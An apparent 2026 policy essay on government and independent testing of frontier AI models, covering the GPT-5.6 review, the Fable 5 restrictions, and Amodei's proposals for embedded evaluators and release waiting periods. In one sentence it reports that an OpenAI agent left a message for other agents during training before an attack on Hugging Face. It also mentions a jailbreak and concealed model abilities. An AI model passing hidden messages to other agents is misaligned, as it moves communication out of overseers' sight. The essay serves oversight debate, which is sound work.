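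The concern this time was the model's capability, not a reported jailbreak. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It acknowledged that benchmark-based thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

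Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions as they came up. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’*. Outsiders can't judge how much safer the review made the models without knowing what those changes were.

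The White House denies that it approved the release, saying that companies submit their models voluntarily. But a week earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI also described its co-operation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, and had been discussing the model with officials since before the order against Anthropic. Still, a government's request is harder to refuse when it has just forced a competitor's product off the market.

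Altman objected less to the testing than to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The distinction is useful because officials who test a model can at least be asked for the results, while those who choose its users can give some companies an advantage over their competitors without having to show that anybody is safer.

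The government was still working out its procedure. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers could share powerful models for up to 30 days before release. It also set an August deadline for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking abilities. Keeping the process secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether officials treat every company alike.

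### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord, though he argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

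Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company accept *embedded evaluators*, independent specialists, for instance from METR, who have ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Ordinary outside testers usually see a model only shortly before release. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the message that one of OpenAI's agents left for others during training in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

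Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors have legal authority over the bank, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. Evaluators without such authority can report a dangerous release but cannot prevent it, and a company that dislikes their reports may be able to end the arrangement. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators, which would stop those companies from ending the arrangement but would not give evaluators the power to prevent a release.

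### Mandatory testing and a waiting period

In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests because they can kill large numbers of people. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It would look for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and there would be protections against favouritism.

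Anthropic's accompanying framework would require each company to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reports that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. If each evaluator independently had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a company that could try three and use the best result would have a 49% chance of getting a pass.

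Amodei's November essay extended his proposals to what happens before release. It sets out five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises along these lines:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Independent testers must examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
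3. Embedded evaluators must have employee-like access to each company.
4. Companies may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

InfoCom adds that under the fifth principle, the government could stop a model's training as well as its release if the model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm. Amodei calls this an early outline.

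The wait in the fourth principle would be several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying out, and regulators could extend it. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. With a 14-day wait, each model could help for 106 days, but with a 90-day wait it could help for only 30. If automation cut the interval between models to 60 days, even a 60-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor. The rule would slow a company more as its research sped up, which fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

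A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough for the result to count as a powerful new model. Officials would need to compare each model with one from several months earlier, not just with the one before it.

ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, has proposed binding federal safety standards, along with disclosures about how well people still oversee automated AI research (ARI, 2026). Companies would have to report any material change within four business days. Regulators would need information like this to decide whether to extend a waiting period, and they would get it during the research instead of months later.

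Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would settle the question of release before anyone built such a system. But to enforce it, officials would need a way to recognise superintelligence, which is unlikely to be easier than agreeing on a test for AGI.

### Captured, slow or overcautious regulators

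Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The complaint is a little unfair, because Amodei's June essay called for limits on the power to block and for protections against favouritism. But the essay gave few details of those protections, and the treatment of Fable 5 is a good reason to want them.

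The Fable 5 case also weakens Le Pogam's argument, because the government acted without a new law. Rejecting Amodei's plan would leave officials with export controls and private requests, which have fewer published standards than a testing law could have. On the day of the order, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

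The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block the release. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer can go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

Suppose five companies each release a new frontier model every two months, and each evaluation takes one team 30 days. Evaluating all 30 models a year would require about two and a half teams working without a break. With two teams, CAISI would complete about 24 evaluations, and about six models a year would reach the public without a full evaluation. A government could easily afford a third team, but it might struggle to hire specialists whom AI companies also want.

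The GPT-5.6 review suggests that officials can work quickly. They finished within two weeks of the preview, although OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month before that. They gave this one prominent model special attention and had OpenAI's experts on hand, so their speed doesn't show how they would manage 30 reviews a year.

Le Pogam also argued that rules for frontier companies would suit those that can afford many lawyers and would keep others out. Fixed costs do burden small firms more. If testing cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million project and 50% to that of a $10 million one. Lawmakers have tried to address this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does for its main duties. Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt whether such exemptions spare them the burden, and recommends judging a law by how it affects them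 in practice.

People have reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes the rules for its own industry, but the waiting period would probably set the leaders back most, because they have the models most useful for research. Anthropic already relies on Claude for much of its AI research, so a 90-day wait would set it back more than it would a start-up that rents its models from someone else.

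Trump has objected that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day delay could use up as much as half of a six-month lead. He proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, which would give American companies more time to be careful. The delay would also set companies back by less than 90 days, because staff could keep working with older models. The plan still depends on export controls working, and a government that required the delay without them would be taking a larger risk.

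### When outside testers cannot tell

A government can move the decision to an independent body, but that body would have much the same tests as the developer. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes quickly. METR is independent of OpenAI but still could not get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

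Outside testers are useful even when their measurements are no better than the company's. They don't lose sales if a model fails a test, and they can run the same test on several companies' models. CAISI, for example, could have tried the Amazon jailbreak on other companies' models before the government restricted Fable 5. A legal right to deeper access would also let outside testers train a model further to check for hidden abilities, which companies often don't allow.

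Tests will not always produce a clear answer, so a testing law has to specify what happens when the results are inconclusive. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer may release the model if CAISI has not finished by the deadline, even if doubts remain. A law could instead require the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before release. That would hold back some harmless models, but it would also give companies a reason to pay for better tests.
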